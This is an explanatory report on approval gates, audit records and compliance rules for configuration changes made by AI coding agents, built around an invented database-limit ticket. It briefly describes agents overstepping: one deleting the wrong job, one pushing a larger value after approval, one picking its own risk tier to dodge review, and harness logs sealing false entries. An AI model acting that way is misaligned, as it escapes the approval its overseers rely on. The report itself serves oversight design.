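# Approval gates and audit records for software changes made by AI agents

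## What is an agent-driven deployment, and what is its record for?

A deployment puts a software change, either new code or a new setting, on the computers that serve customers. In an agent-driven deployment, an AI agent does some of the work between the request for a change and its deployment. An agent here means a language model that repeatedly chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. The tools may let it read and edit files, run tests, propose a change to the code's owners, or start a release.

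A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into tool calls, returns the results and prompts the model for its next step. The harness usually also writes the log of the run, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of such logs, defines a harness as software that does both jobs. To act on anything beyond its own workspace, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or short-lived token that another system accepts as proof of which account is acting. That system logs the account but cannot tell who or what was using it.

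Most figures on how common this has become come from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes to its model Claude more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its main body of code) as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic concedes that its method of attributing them has gaps. GitHub, the largest host of software code, reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposals to change a body of code) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 software companies and found that agents were responsible for a smaller share of pull requests, 10.8% as of March 2026, according to UA.News'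 *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Their study covered only software companies, while GitHub's figure covers its whole platform, so the gap does not show that either count is wrong.

### One change, from ticket to database

Consider an invented example. A payments company has a database that accepts at most 200 connections, or open lines to programs, at once. On busy days, programs wait for a free one. An engineer opens ticket OPS-412 and asks an agent to raise the limit to 400 on the production database, the live system that customers depend on. The company also keeps a staging database, a copy for rehearsing changes, with a nearly identical name.

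The agent edits a configuration file, a text file that specifies how the database should be set up, and replaces 200 with 400. It never touches the database itself. The file sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every past version. Saving the edit there creates a commit, which records the changed lines with an author name, a time and a message. The agent commits under its own account, `config-agent`, and opens a pull request. A second engineer reads the changed line, approves it and merges it. The repository host blocks the merge until someone other than the author approves, which makes the review a simple approval gate, a control that holds an action until an authorised party approves it.

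The merge starts the pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys a software change. According to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, a submission can trigger automated tests, checks on existing features and security scans during the testing stage. GitHub's service for running these workflows handled 3.26 billion runs in September 2026, so hardly anyone watches an individual run. The payments company's pipeline deploys changes from several agents and people under one credential, which belongs to an account called `deploy-prod`. Once the tests pass, the pipeline presents the credential to the cloud provider that hosts the database and instructs the provider to apply the new limit.

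The database may not accept 400 connections yet, because some database programs read this setting only when they start. The file and the provider's settings can both show 400 while the running database still rejects the 201st connection.

Six systems write a log entry along the way.

| Step | Writer of the entry | What the entry holds | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ticket system | The requester's account, the wording of OPS-412, the time | The work that follows, unless someone copies it in |
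| Edit | Harness | The agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results | Events after the run ends, and anything the harness leaves out |
| Review and merge | Repository host | The changed line, the accounts that approved and merged it | What the reviewer understood; whether a deployment followed |
| Deployment | Pipeline | The commit it started from, the outcome of each step | The reason for the change; what the provider did with the instruction |
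| New setting | Cloud provider | The account `deploy-prod`, the database's identifier, the new value | The agent or person behind the account |
| Effect | Database | Restarts, refused connections, the limit in force | The ticket, the commit and the approval |

Real logs vary in how much of this they keep, and an operator may have to switch some of them on. Even when all six are available, their entries are not linked automatically. The ticket records the requester's name, the commit records `config-agent`, and the cloud provider's log records only `deploy-prod`. The commit message includes the text "OPS-412" only if the agent adds it, and in this set-up the text never reaches the provider or the database. An engineer who starts from the database's log during an outage has to trace the change back by comparing times, and on a busy pipeline several changes may fall within the same few minutes.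 The engineer could avoid this guesswork with a correlation identifier, a value carried through every log so that entries about one change can be joined.

### Four questions for a reader who was not there

People turn to such a record when a change has gone wrong, when an auditor picks it as a sample, or when a customer wants to know whether the company keeps its promises about agents. Most of them were not present. The agent cannot fill the gaps for them afterwards either, because its run is over, and a model that someone questions later has little to go on except the same logs. For OPS-412 the reader needs to establish:

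1. Who approved the change, and did the approval cover a limit of 400 on the production database?
2. Which credential made the change, and who or what was using it?
3. Which system did the change reach, production or staging?
4. What resulted? Did the limit in force become 400, and did anything else change with it?

Software teams check the commit history first. It is good evidence of which text changed, and the repository host can add who approved the merge, but the history does not show what happened after the merge. The file's history would look the same if the pipeline failed, if it applied the file to staging, or if someone reversed the change an hour later outside the repository. The history also does not show which credential the cloud provider accepted. Even the author name may be wrong, because the software making the commit supplies it, and Git, the program that most repositories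 run on, by default accepts whatever name it receives.

A chat transcript covers the period before the commit. It shows what the engineer asked for, perhaps a typed "yes, go ahead", and a final message from the agent that the limit is now 400. In this case the model never connected to the database, so its final message is at best an inference from the pipeline's report. The "yes" is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a constructed case in which an agent emails a document to an outside address after a confirmation in its chat window, but the server that issues permissions holds none for that email. The chat entry establishes very little beyond the fact that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account.

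Logs can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action appears in a log and whether a reader can reconstruct it from the log. The paper proposes Action Coverage Rate to measure whether the relevant actions appear, and Record Fidelity to measure whether enough fields are preserved. Its example is a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, which scores well on coverage and poorly on fidelity. The OPS-412 equivalent would be an entry reading "configuration updated, success", without the number 400 or the name of the database. These are the change's effect-setting arguments, the values that determine what an action does. Without them, nobody can compare what the reviewer approved with what the pipeline did.

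To confirm that a person approved this change, an auditor needs the entry from the run itself. A company might offer the pipeline's settings as proof, and they may well require approval for every production change, but they don't show whether anyone approved this one. Zhao's email agent also had an approval step in its configuration. That showed how the operator had set up the agent, but not whether the emails sent in March met the firm's policy, because the configuration didn't include the emails themselves.

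### Occurrence, completeness and integrity

Even if all six entries for OPS-412 exist and agree with one another, the reader still has to decide how far to rely on them. Financial auditors have terms for this that also work well here. Zhao takes two of them from ISA 315, an international auditing standard, and adds a third.

*Occurrence* means that the events in the record happened. A harness log that reports a passing test fails on occurrence if no test ran. *Completeness* means that every event of the relevant kind is in the record. Suppose the pipeline set the limit to 400, and an hour later an engineer raised it to 600 by hand through the provider's website. A record drawn only from the pipeline would be accurate in every entry but would still mislead readers about the state of the database. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. If the second engineer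 approved the change at 14:10, after a deployment at 14:00, and someone later edits the approval to read 13:50, the record loses its integrity and falsely shows that approval came before deployment.

To test occurrence, an auditor starts from an entry in the company's record and looks for evidence of it elsewhere. For example, if the pipeline's log shows a new limit, the cloud provider's log should show one too. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the provider's list of every change to the database's settings that month and looks for each one in the company's record. Zhao recommends doing both tests against a record that the agent does not write. Completeness is harder to establish because a log with a missing entry can look the same as a complete one.

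Three techniques protect a log against later changes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file or log entry, and changing even one character of the input produces a different string. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given text, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the link to the next.

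If *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is the text of the *n*th entry, the log stores *h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁) beside that entry. If someone changes the approval time of OPS-412 from 14:10 to 13:50, the hash of that entry no longer matches the value used to compute the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the edit by recomputing the hashes from that entry onward. A checkpoint reveals this because another party keeps a copy of a recent hash, which the rewritten chain will not reproduce.

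In this example, hashes can also link the approval to the pipeline's log, though different systems wrote them. Git identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the contents of the files. If the approval and the log contain the same commit hash, a reader can tell that the pipeline started from the version the reviewer approved, even if the file changed a day later. The matching hashes still don't show which database received the setting.

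None of these devices can supply a missing entry. In Zhao's email case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification, and lists three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Checking the signatures again will not help to choose between these explanations, but an entry from outside the agent's log might, such as the gateway's own note of which program sent the message.

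The same devices cannot establish occurrence if the writer of the log recorded the event wrongly in the first place. Dai and colleagues use "seal" for a hash chain or signature that a harness computes over its own record, and such a seal still verifies when the entry is false. For OPS-412, the harness log is the most exposed of the six to this problem, because the same software carried out the agent's tool calls and logged them.

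## What do laws and standards require the record to contain?

Most of the rules that apply to a change like OPS-412 are older than AI agents. Change-control rules require a company to show that someone approved the change, and logging rules require its systems to record which account did what, and when. A company can comply with both and still be unable to show that a given approval and a given log entry belong to the same change.

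### Rules for any software change

The most detailed of these rules are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US government's standards institute. Federal agencies must use it, and other organisations adopt it through contracts or local rules. According to Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, for example, a Texas state department required the university to apply the catalogue's control on log content by January 2023. NIST's August 2025 update to the catalogue did not revise the four controls that matter most here: AU-3, AU-10, CM-3 and CM-5.

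AU-3 requires a log entry to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. NIST's guidance, which Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reproduces, suggests a user or process identifier for the identity and a success or failure flag for the outcome. The cloud provider's entry for OPS-412 would come close to meeting AU-3 if it also had such a flag, because AU-3 does not require it to name the agent or person behind `deploy-prod`. An enhancement, AU-3(1), lets an organisation add fields it chooses. NIST's examples include the identities of individual users of a group account.

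AU-10 requires more proof, but for fewer events. An organisation must have "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on behalf of one, performed certain actions, which the organisation chooses. An agent working for an engineer fits that wording reasonably well. NIST mentions approving a procurement request as one possible action and digital signatures as one way to get the evidence. The payments company could put production approvals on its list and have the second engineer digitally sign each one, or it could leave them off. NIST's standard selections of controls, called baselines, include AU-10 only for high-impact systems.

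CM-3 and CM-5 deal with the change itself. CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change it will control, review each proposal, approve or reject it, document the decision and keep a record. The organisation chooses which fields the record contains. CM-5 requires it to define, approve and enforce restrictions on who may make changes. The payments company would therefore have to decide whether `deploy-prod` may alter the production database, but a standing permission does not show that anyone approved a limit of 400.

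Companies that handle card payments also have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, usually because their contracts with banks and card networks require it. Requirement 6.5.1, which WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* reproduces, says that procedures for changing production systems must include a reason for the change and a description of it, its security impact, documented approval by authorised parties, security testing, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. Under Requirement 10.2.2, each log entry must include a user identification, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded or failed, its origin, and the name of the affected data, component or service.

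SOC 2 has looser requirements. It is a report in which an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls, usually because customers ask for one. Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, design, test, approve, document and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives, but does not specify which fields the record must contain. The company describes its own controls and the accountant tests them, so the evidence for OPS-412 would probably be the approved pull request and the test results.

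The last four columns of this table correspond to the four questions a reader has about OPS-412.

| Rule | What the company must have | Who approved it? | Which credential? | Which system? | What resulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AU-3 | Event type, time, place, source, outcome, identities | No | Account or process | Yes | Success or failure |
| NIST AU-10 | Proof of who performed the actions it has listed | If approvals are listed | If deployments are listed | No | No |
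| NIST CM-3 | Documented decisions and records of controlled changes | Yes | No | No set field | No set field |
| NIST CM-5 | Approved and enforced limits on who may make changes | Approval of access only | Who may act, not who did | No | No |
| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | Reason, description, security impact, approval, testing, fallback | Yes | No | If the description names it | Security tests |
| PCI DSS 10.2.2 | User, event type, time, success or failure, origin, affected component | No | User identification | Yes | Success or failure |
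| SOC 2 CC8.1 | Authorised, tested, approved and documented changes; no set fields | Yes | No | No set field | Tests |

None of the seven rules expressly requires the record to include the number 400. The description under PCI DSS 6.5.1 might include it, but "raise the connection limit" is also a description. NIST's AU-6(8), a control on reviewing logs, comes closer. It calls for analysis of the full text of privileged commands, including their parameters, which is possible only if the logs keep those parameters. However, AU-6(8) is optional, and none of NIST's baselines includes it.

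The result column also holds little information, because the cloud provider can log a success before the database accepts 400 connections. NIST's guidance on AU-3 mentions event-specific results alongside success and failure, so an entry could include the connection limit in force, but a company can meet the control by recording only success or failure.

The larger gap is in how the records required by different rows are linked. PCI DSS 6.5.1 does not require the ticket number to appear in the database's log, and 10.2.2 does not require a log entry to refer to an approval. NIST's AU-6(3) does call for correlating records from different stores, but it does not prescribe a shared identifier. An auditor may have to rely on timestamps. AU-8 helps a little by requiring timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time or with a known offset from it, but the organisation chooses how precise they are. If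 the repository host recorded approvals only to the minute, an auditor could not prove from the timestamps whether an approval came before a deployment in the same minute.

PCI DSS goes further than the others in identifying the person behind a system account. Requirement 8.6.1, a best practice until 31 March 2025 and mandatory since, applies to accounts such as `deploy-prod` if someone can log in to them as they would to an ordinary user account. The company must prevent such logins except in exceptional circumstances. When it allows one, management must approve it, the company must confirm the user's identity beforehand, and every action must be attributable to an individual.

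That rule does not cover a pipeline that uses the credential automatically. The PCI Security Standards Council defines interactive login as something a person does, and its rule on multi-factor authentication for access to card data likewise exempts system accounts that perform automated functions. An agent that opens a session as `deploy-prod` and runs commands one at a time doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it behaves like a user at a keyboard but isn't a person. The Council says it restricts interactive use because otherwise nobody can trace or answer for the actions taken, and this reason applies equally to the agent. Treating the agent's session as interactive therefore seems safer, although the requirement's wording is unclear on this point.

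### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act's relevant duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk in two main ways. It may be a product covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices or lifts, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, access to essential services, and critical infrastructure.

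Neither annex lists editing configuration files or opening pull requests, and an agent does not become high-risk merely because a mistake would be expensive or because its employer is a financial firm. Most deployment agents will fall outside for the same reason. A few variations are harder to dismiss:

- **The agent protects critical infrastructure.** Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. That sounds broad enough to take in a data centre's deployment agent, but the Act's recitals describe such components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people and property. Their examples include fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Changing a connection limit is not protection in that sense.
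- **The agent also manages people.** If it assigned tickets to engineers on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits, or evaluated their performance, that use could come under the employment heading.
- **The agent changes a high-risk system.** Suppose it edits software that scores people's creditworthiness. The scoring system is high-risk, and the agent that maintains it need not be. The edit may still be a "substantial modification" of the scoring system, in which case that system needs a fresh conformity assessment and its provider needs good evidence of what changed.

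Some uses listed in Annex III are not classed as high-risk because the AI performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception does not apply if the AI profiles people. A provider that relies on it has to document its reasoning.

If a system does qualify, Article 12 requires it to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. No equivalent field would be required for the person who approves a deployment agent's changes.

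Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. An approval gate could be part of that design, but outside remote biometric identification, the article does not require that a person approve each action or that each approval be logged.

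Article 26(6) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them, unless other law provides otherwise. If an agent runs as a vendor's service, the payments company might hold the repository host's entries while the vendor keeps the harness log. Article 26(6) would not make the company responsible for that log, which it does not control. The provider has its own retention duty under Article 19. PCI DSS sets a longer period of 12 months for audit logs, with the latest three months immediately available.

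None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment to the Act moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

### The IETF's draft on agent identity

The closest thing to a field list written for agents comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model of the functions a company needs to identify its agents and control what they may do. AIMS treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and gives it its own verifiable identity so that it does not have to use a person's account.

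AIMS mostly assembles existing standards. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a co-author recalls that proposals for agent identity kept reinventing things that already worked, and concludes: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Kasselman and colleagues published the first version of AIMS in March 2026 as `draft-klrc-aiagent-auth`. Its authors came from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity, and authors from OpenAI and Okta joined in later versions.

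In June 2026 the draft by Kasselman and colleagues was not yet listed on *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, the page of the IETF working group on identities for running programs. At a July meeting, one of the draft's authors asked the group to adopt it. According to the IETF minutes, several participants supported the request, one objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether it could separate agents from workloads. The group adopted the draft in September. Its official status page, last updated on 9 September, lists `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` as its replacement.

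The last version under the old name, numbered 03 and dated 6 July 2026, requires audit events to record at least seven fields. Here they are with the values they might have when the agent in OPS-412 opens its pull request:

1. The agent's authenticated identifier: the workload identity of `config-agent`.
2. The delegated subject, meaning the person or system on whose behalf the agent acts, if there is one: the engineer who opened the ticket.
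3. The resource or tool the agent is accessing: the repository.
4. The action the agent requested and the authorization decision: open a pull request, allowed.
5. The time and a correlation identifier for the transaction or request.
6. Any assessment of the agent's software and surroundings, or of risk, that influenced the decision: for example, a check that the harness is an approved version.
7. Any withdrawal of access or other remedial step, and its cause: none in this case.

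Several of these improve on the older rules. Under AU-3, an account or process identifier is enough, while AIMS identifies the agent separately from the person it acts for. AIMS also requires a correlation identifier, which none of the rules in the table does. Kasselman and colleagues also require tamper-evident logs but leave the retention period to each organisation's security policy.

The draft's minimum requirements leave out the arguments that determine an action's effect. The action field could read "Change database settings, allowed" whether the new limit was 400 or 4,000. A company may add the value to that field, but the draft does not require it.

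The list also has no explicit outcome field. An authorization decision comes before the action, so an entry can correctly read "allowed" for a deployment that then failed. AIMS requires less here than AU-3 or PCI DSS 10.2.2. Elsewhere, the draft requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour after execution, and it recommends that operators be able to trace a task to the actions that resulted. A strict assessor could argue that this already implies recording arguments and outcomes, but a company working only from the seven fields could easily miss it.

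The draft has no separate field for the approver. In OPS-412, the delegated subject is the engineer who requested the change, while the second engineer reviewed and approved it. The draft requires an agent to tie a user's confirmation to a grant, which is a permission that an authorization server issues and records, but the minimum fields do not include a reference to that grant.

The draft's basic model also leaves out communication within or between the tools, services and resources that an agent uses, which is a problem for changes that go through a pipeline. For OPS-412, a record of only the agent's own requests would end at the pull request and omit the production database. If the agent called the cloud provider directly, the same seven fields would at least identify the database as the resource.

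An Internet-Draft creates no legal duty. "MUST" in its text marks what an implementation has to do to conform, but a company has to conform only if a contract, a regulator or its own policy requires it. The IETF treats Internet-Drafts as works in progress, valid for at most six months, and its working group can still change the seven fields. The July version was intended only for "Informational" status, which is outside the IETF's standards track.

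### Logging standards in preparation

Two other documents could supply some of the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging by AI systems. In 2025 it reached the Draft International Standard stage, when national standards bodies vote and comment. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

The European text could have more effect on companies in the EU, because the AI Act gives a legal benefit to those that follow a harmonised standard. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system complying with the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A draft does not create this presumption, and an ISO standard does not create it automatically. Following either text would remain voluntary, and neither could make an ordinary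 deployment agent high-risk.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents and took comments until April. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements.

The other route is a set of control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025. An overlay selects controls from the existing catalogue and adapts them for a particular kind of system. The proposal includes one overlay for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Organisations that already use the catalogue could adopt an overlay without taking on a new standard. An overlay could, for instance, require AU-3 entries to name both the agent and the person it acts for, or add production approvals to the actions that AU-10 covers. The proposal does not change the existing controls.

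## How does an approval gate work, and what does a recorded approval prove?

An approval gate can supply the link between approval and action that the older rules leave out, because it connects the proposal, the approver and the software that will carry out the action. Gates vary widely in how much of this they record, and some record only that somebody clicked "yes".

### From proposal to result

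Suppose the payments company builds a stricter gate for OPS-412 than its usual pull-request review. The gate first classifies the change by risk. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends three tiers in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*. Low-risk changes need only automated checks, medium-risk changes also need a peer's review, and high-risk changes need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. AWS wrote this for changes to agents themselves, such as a new model, but the tiers work equally well for changes that agents make. A fixed rule should assign the tier based on the target and type of change, because an agent that could choose the tier could avoid having a reviewer. The automated checks run before any human review, so that nobody spends time reviewing a change that fails its tests.

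The gate then freezes the proposal by storing the exact action and computing a hash of it. A description is not enough, because it can leave out the detail that is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* recounts a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approver who saw only "cancel the user's job" would have had no reason to object. For OPS-412, the frozen proposal gives the database's full identifier, the setting, the current value of 200 and the new value of 400. A proposal should also avoid phrases such as "the latest version of the file", because the hash of that phrase stays the same when the file changes.

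Next, the gate shows the proposal to an approver. According to *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Elastic, the approver needs to know what they are deciding, what evidence supports the proposal, which target and values the action will use, how much it could disrupt, and what happens if they decline or do nothing. Elastic places the pause for approval directly before the first step that increases the impact on a live system. If the pause comes before the agent has gathered its evidence, the approver has little to judge, and if it comes after the action, they can only ratify it.

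Sometimes nobody answers an approval request. Elastic's workflow step waits indefinitely by default, so its example limits the whole run to 30 minutes, and Elastic warns against treating silence as approval. AWS would let low-risk changes through automatically after a timeout and send riskier ones to a backup approver. If a company adopts this approach, the log entry for a change let through automatically should record that a timeout rule allowed it and should not name an approver.

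If the approver agrees, a server outside the agent issues a grant. The executor, the program that carries out the action (the pipeline in OPS-412), checks this grant just before it acts. The gate then adds the result to the same record, including any steps the executor skipped. The record should also include refusals, along with the refused proposals.

An approval record can easily omit the approver's identity. Elastic says a gate should link that identity to the evidence, the action, the deadline and the outcome. But the form in its sample code collects only a yes or no and optional notes, and a sample message to the on-call engineers puts those notes after "Approved by", where the approver's name should be. The product may keep the reviewer's login elsewhere, but a gate should always take the approver's name from the login, never from a text box.

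### Four common gates

Software teams already use several kinds of gate, which stop the work at different points.

| Gate | What waits | What the approver sees | What can still change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the agent's interface | One tool call | The command | Files or settings that the command reads |
| Required pull-request review | The merge | The changed lines | The pipeline's settings, including its target |
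| Protected deployment environment | The pipeline job that deploys | The commit and the environment's name | Values that the job looks up as it runs |
| Saved infrastructure plan, applied unchanged | The change to the live system | Old and new values for each component | The live system |

A prompt in the agent's interface is the quickest to answer, but it covers the least. In OPS-412, the agent would prompt for the file edit, the commit and the pull request, none of which touches the database. The harness displays the prompt and logs the answer, so the record of that answer is no more reliable than the rest of the harness's log.

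A required pull-request review is stronger because the agent cannot merge without it. The approval covers a particular version of the file, but the pipeline's settings determine where that file is applied, and the reviewer may never see those settings.

A protected deployment environment moves the approval decision closer to the deployment. On GitHub, a team can define an environment called "production" and list the people who may approve deployments to it. A pipeline job that uses the environment then waits for one of them to approve it, and GitHub withholds the environment's credentials from the job until then. The approver still approves a job, which may calculate some of its values only when it runs.

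A saved plan removes most of that uncertainty. Infrastructure tools such as Terraform compare the configuration file with their own record of the live system and list the changes they would make. For OPS-412, the list would have one line, changing the limit on the production database from 200 to 400. A team can save this plan, have someone approve it, and then have the tool apply exactly that plan. The benefit is lost if the pipeline calculates a new plan after the approval, which is an easy mistake because the two plans usually match. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its record of the system has changed since, but it may not detect a change made by hand through the provider's website.

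These gates work well together. The payments company could review the text in the pull request, then hold the saved plan in a protected environment until someone approves it.

### What a bound approval contains

A bound approval needs seven fields and is valid only for an exact action on an exact target, for a limited time and a limited number of uses.

| Field | Value for OPS-412 |
|---|---|
| Approver, *a* | The reviewing engineer's account |
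| Issuer, *s* | The company's authorization server |
| Policy version, *v* | Production change policy, version 12 |
| Action hash, *h* | The hash of the frozen proposal |
| Target, *t* | The provider's full identifier for the production database |
| Expiry, *e* | 15:00 the same day |
| Number of uses, *n* | 1 |

The policy version lets a later reader check whether the engineer had authority to approve this change at the time, even if the company has since tightened its rules. The hash also covers the target, but the record stores the target in its own field because nobody can read it from the hash.

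The issuer signs all seven fields together. Let *G* be the signed approval, *x* the action that the executor is about to perform, *τ* the current time and *u* the number of times that the executor has already used *G*. The executor goes ahead only if every part of this formula is true:

allow(*G*, *x*, *τ*) = valid(*G*, *s*) ∧ may(*a*, *x*, *v*) ∧ *H*(*x*) = *h* ∧ target(*x*) = *t* ∧ *τ* < *e* ∧ *u* < *n*

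The symbol ∧ means "and". The term valid(*G*, *s*) is true if the signature verifies and the executor trusts the issuer. The term may(*a*, *x*, *v*) is true if version *v* of the policy is in force and lets this person approve this action.

The executor must compute *H*(*x*) from the instruction it is about to send. If it hashes the agent's description of that instruction, a wrong description will pass. Both sides also need to write the action in the same format, since an extra space would produce a different hash and block a legitimate change. The executor also has to check *u* and increase it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two pipeline runs that start together could both read *u* = 0 and both use an approval meant for one.

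### When something changes after the approval

Suppose the reviewer approves the limit of 400 at 14:10. At 14:20 the agent decides 400 will not be enough and pushes a new commit with a limit of 4,000. If the repository host keeps the earlier approval, anyone can merge the new limit even though the reviewer approved only 400, and the pull request will show the reviewer's name beside it.

Repository hosts can prevent this by dismissing stale approvals: when a new commit arrives, the host cancels the earlier approval, and the reviewer has to look again before the merge. GitHub offers this as a setting. The executor's check gives the same protection later in the process, because the hash of an action containing 4,000 does not equal *h*.

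The system can also change while the file stays the same. At 14:30 another engineer moves the production database to a smaller machine, which has enough memory for 200 connections but not for 400. Nobody has pushed a commit, so the host does not dismiss the approval. The hash, target and expiry checks also pass. The pipeline applies the limit that the reviewer approved, and the database runs out of memory.

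To catch this, the frozen proposal has to include the conditions that the reviewer relied on, for example a present limit of 200 and the size of the machine. If *c* stands for those conditions, the executor adds one more test before acting:

state(*t*, *τ*) = *c*

This catches only the conditions that somebody thought to list. If the list is very long, reviewers would have to approve the same proposal repeatedly, because busy systems change constantly. A short expiry time is less precise, but it also guards against changes that nobody foresaw, since less can happen in 20 minutes than in a week.

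### Why a "yes" in the chat window is not enough

Under AIMS, the IETF's draft model for agent identity, confirmation in an interface, such as a typed "yes, go ahead", does not by itself constitute authorization. The confirmation must be bound to a verifiable grant issued by an authorization server, and the agent must not treat the local confirmation as sufficient. This rule is in section 10.6 of the March 2026 version (Kasselman et al.) and section 10.7 of the July version (IETF, 2026).

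The draft suggests using a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) to turn the "yes" into a grant. The agent sends a request to the authorization server, which contacts the user through a separate channel, such as a notification on their phone. The user approves or denies the request there, and the agent never handles their password. The server then has evidence of the answer that does not depend on the harness's log.

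A grant can satisfy the AIMS rule and still be too vague to count as a bound approval, because the rule does not set how much detail the grant must contain. AIMS builds on the OAuth permission framework, in which many grants cover a broad category of action. Such a grant would satisfy the rule without stating the new limit.

The IETF draft's section on transaction tokens comes closer to what an executor needs. A server ties each of these short-lived tokens to the details of one transaction, and the token stops working if someone alters those details, for example by increasing an amount. The draft proposes them for calls between components inside a tool or service, mainly to limit the harm from a stolen token. A company could use the same technique to carry a bound approval from the authorization server to its pipeline.

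Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through a task, because the client, here the agent, starts the request. In OPS-412, the cloud provider might tell the pipeline that the new limit will take effect only after a restart, which would interrupt payments. The reviewer approved the new setting without knowing about a restart, and the agent's run may be over by the time the pipeline receives the reply. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how the system should contact the user then, and say that more specification work may be necessary. In the meantime, the pipeline could stop, record what it has already changed and submit the restart as a new proposal.

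### Does an approval show judgement?

A bound approval for OPS-412 shows that someone using the reviewer's account agreed to a limit of 400 on the production database. It doesn't show whether that person considered the change carefully or approved it with little thought.

The most direct measurements come from permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). As Anthropic concedes, most of the commands are probably safe, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. To test how people respond to unsafe commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected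 it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

These figures need some caution, partly because the testers were not working on their own projects. They had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about what it might damage. An engineer responsible for a live payments database would probably do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated classifier by default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

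Many actions run without a person reviewing them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts. A log entry that reads "allowed" is therefore ambiguous unless it also shows whether a person, a saved rule or a classifier allowed the action.

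Pull-request reviewers usually have more time and context than someone answering a prompt, but they now have much more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals with no comment.

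A silent approval may be adequate for a one-line change like OPS-412. He and colleagues also found that the rate of reverts, where developers undo a merged change, stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. These rates are the best evidence in the study that thinner review did little harm, although they reflect only mistakes that somebody noticed. Automated accounts produced about 38% of the company's review entries, which is a reason for caution when using review counts as evidence.

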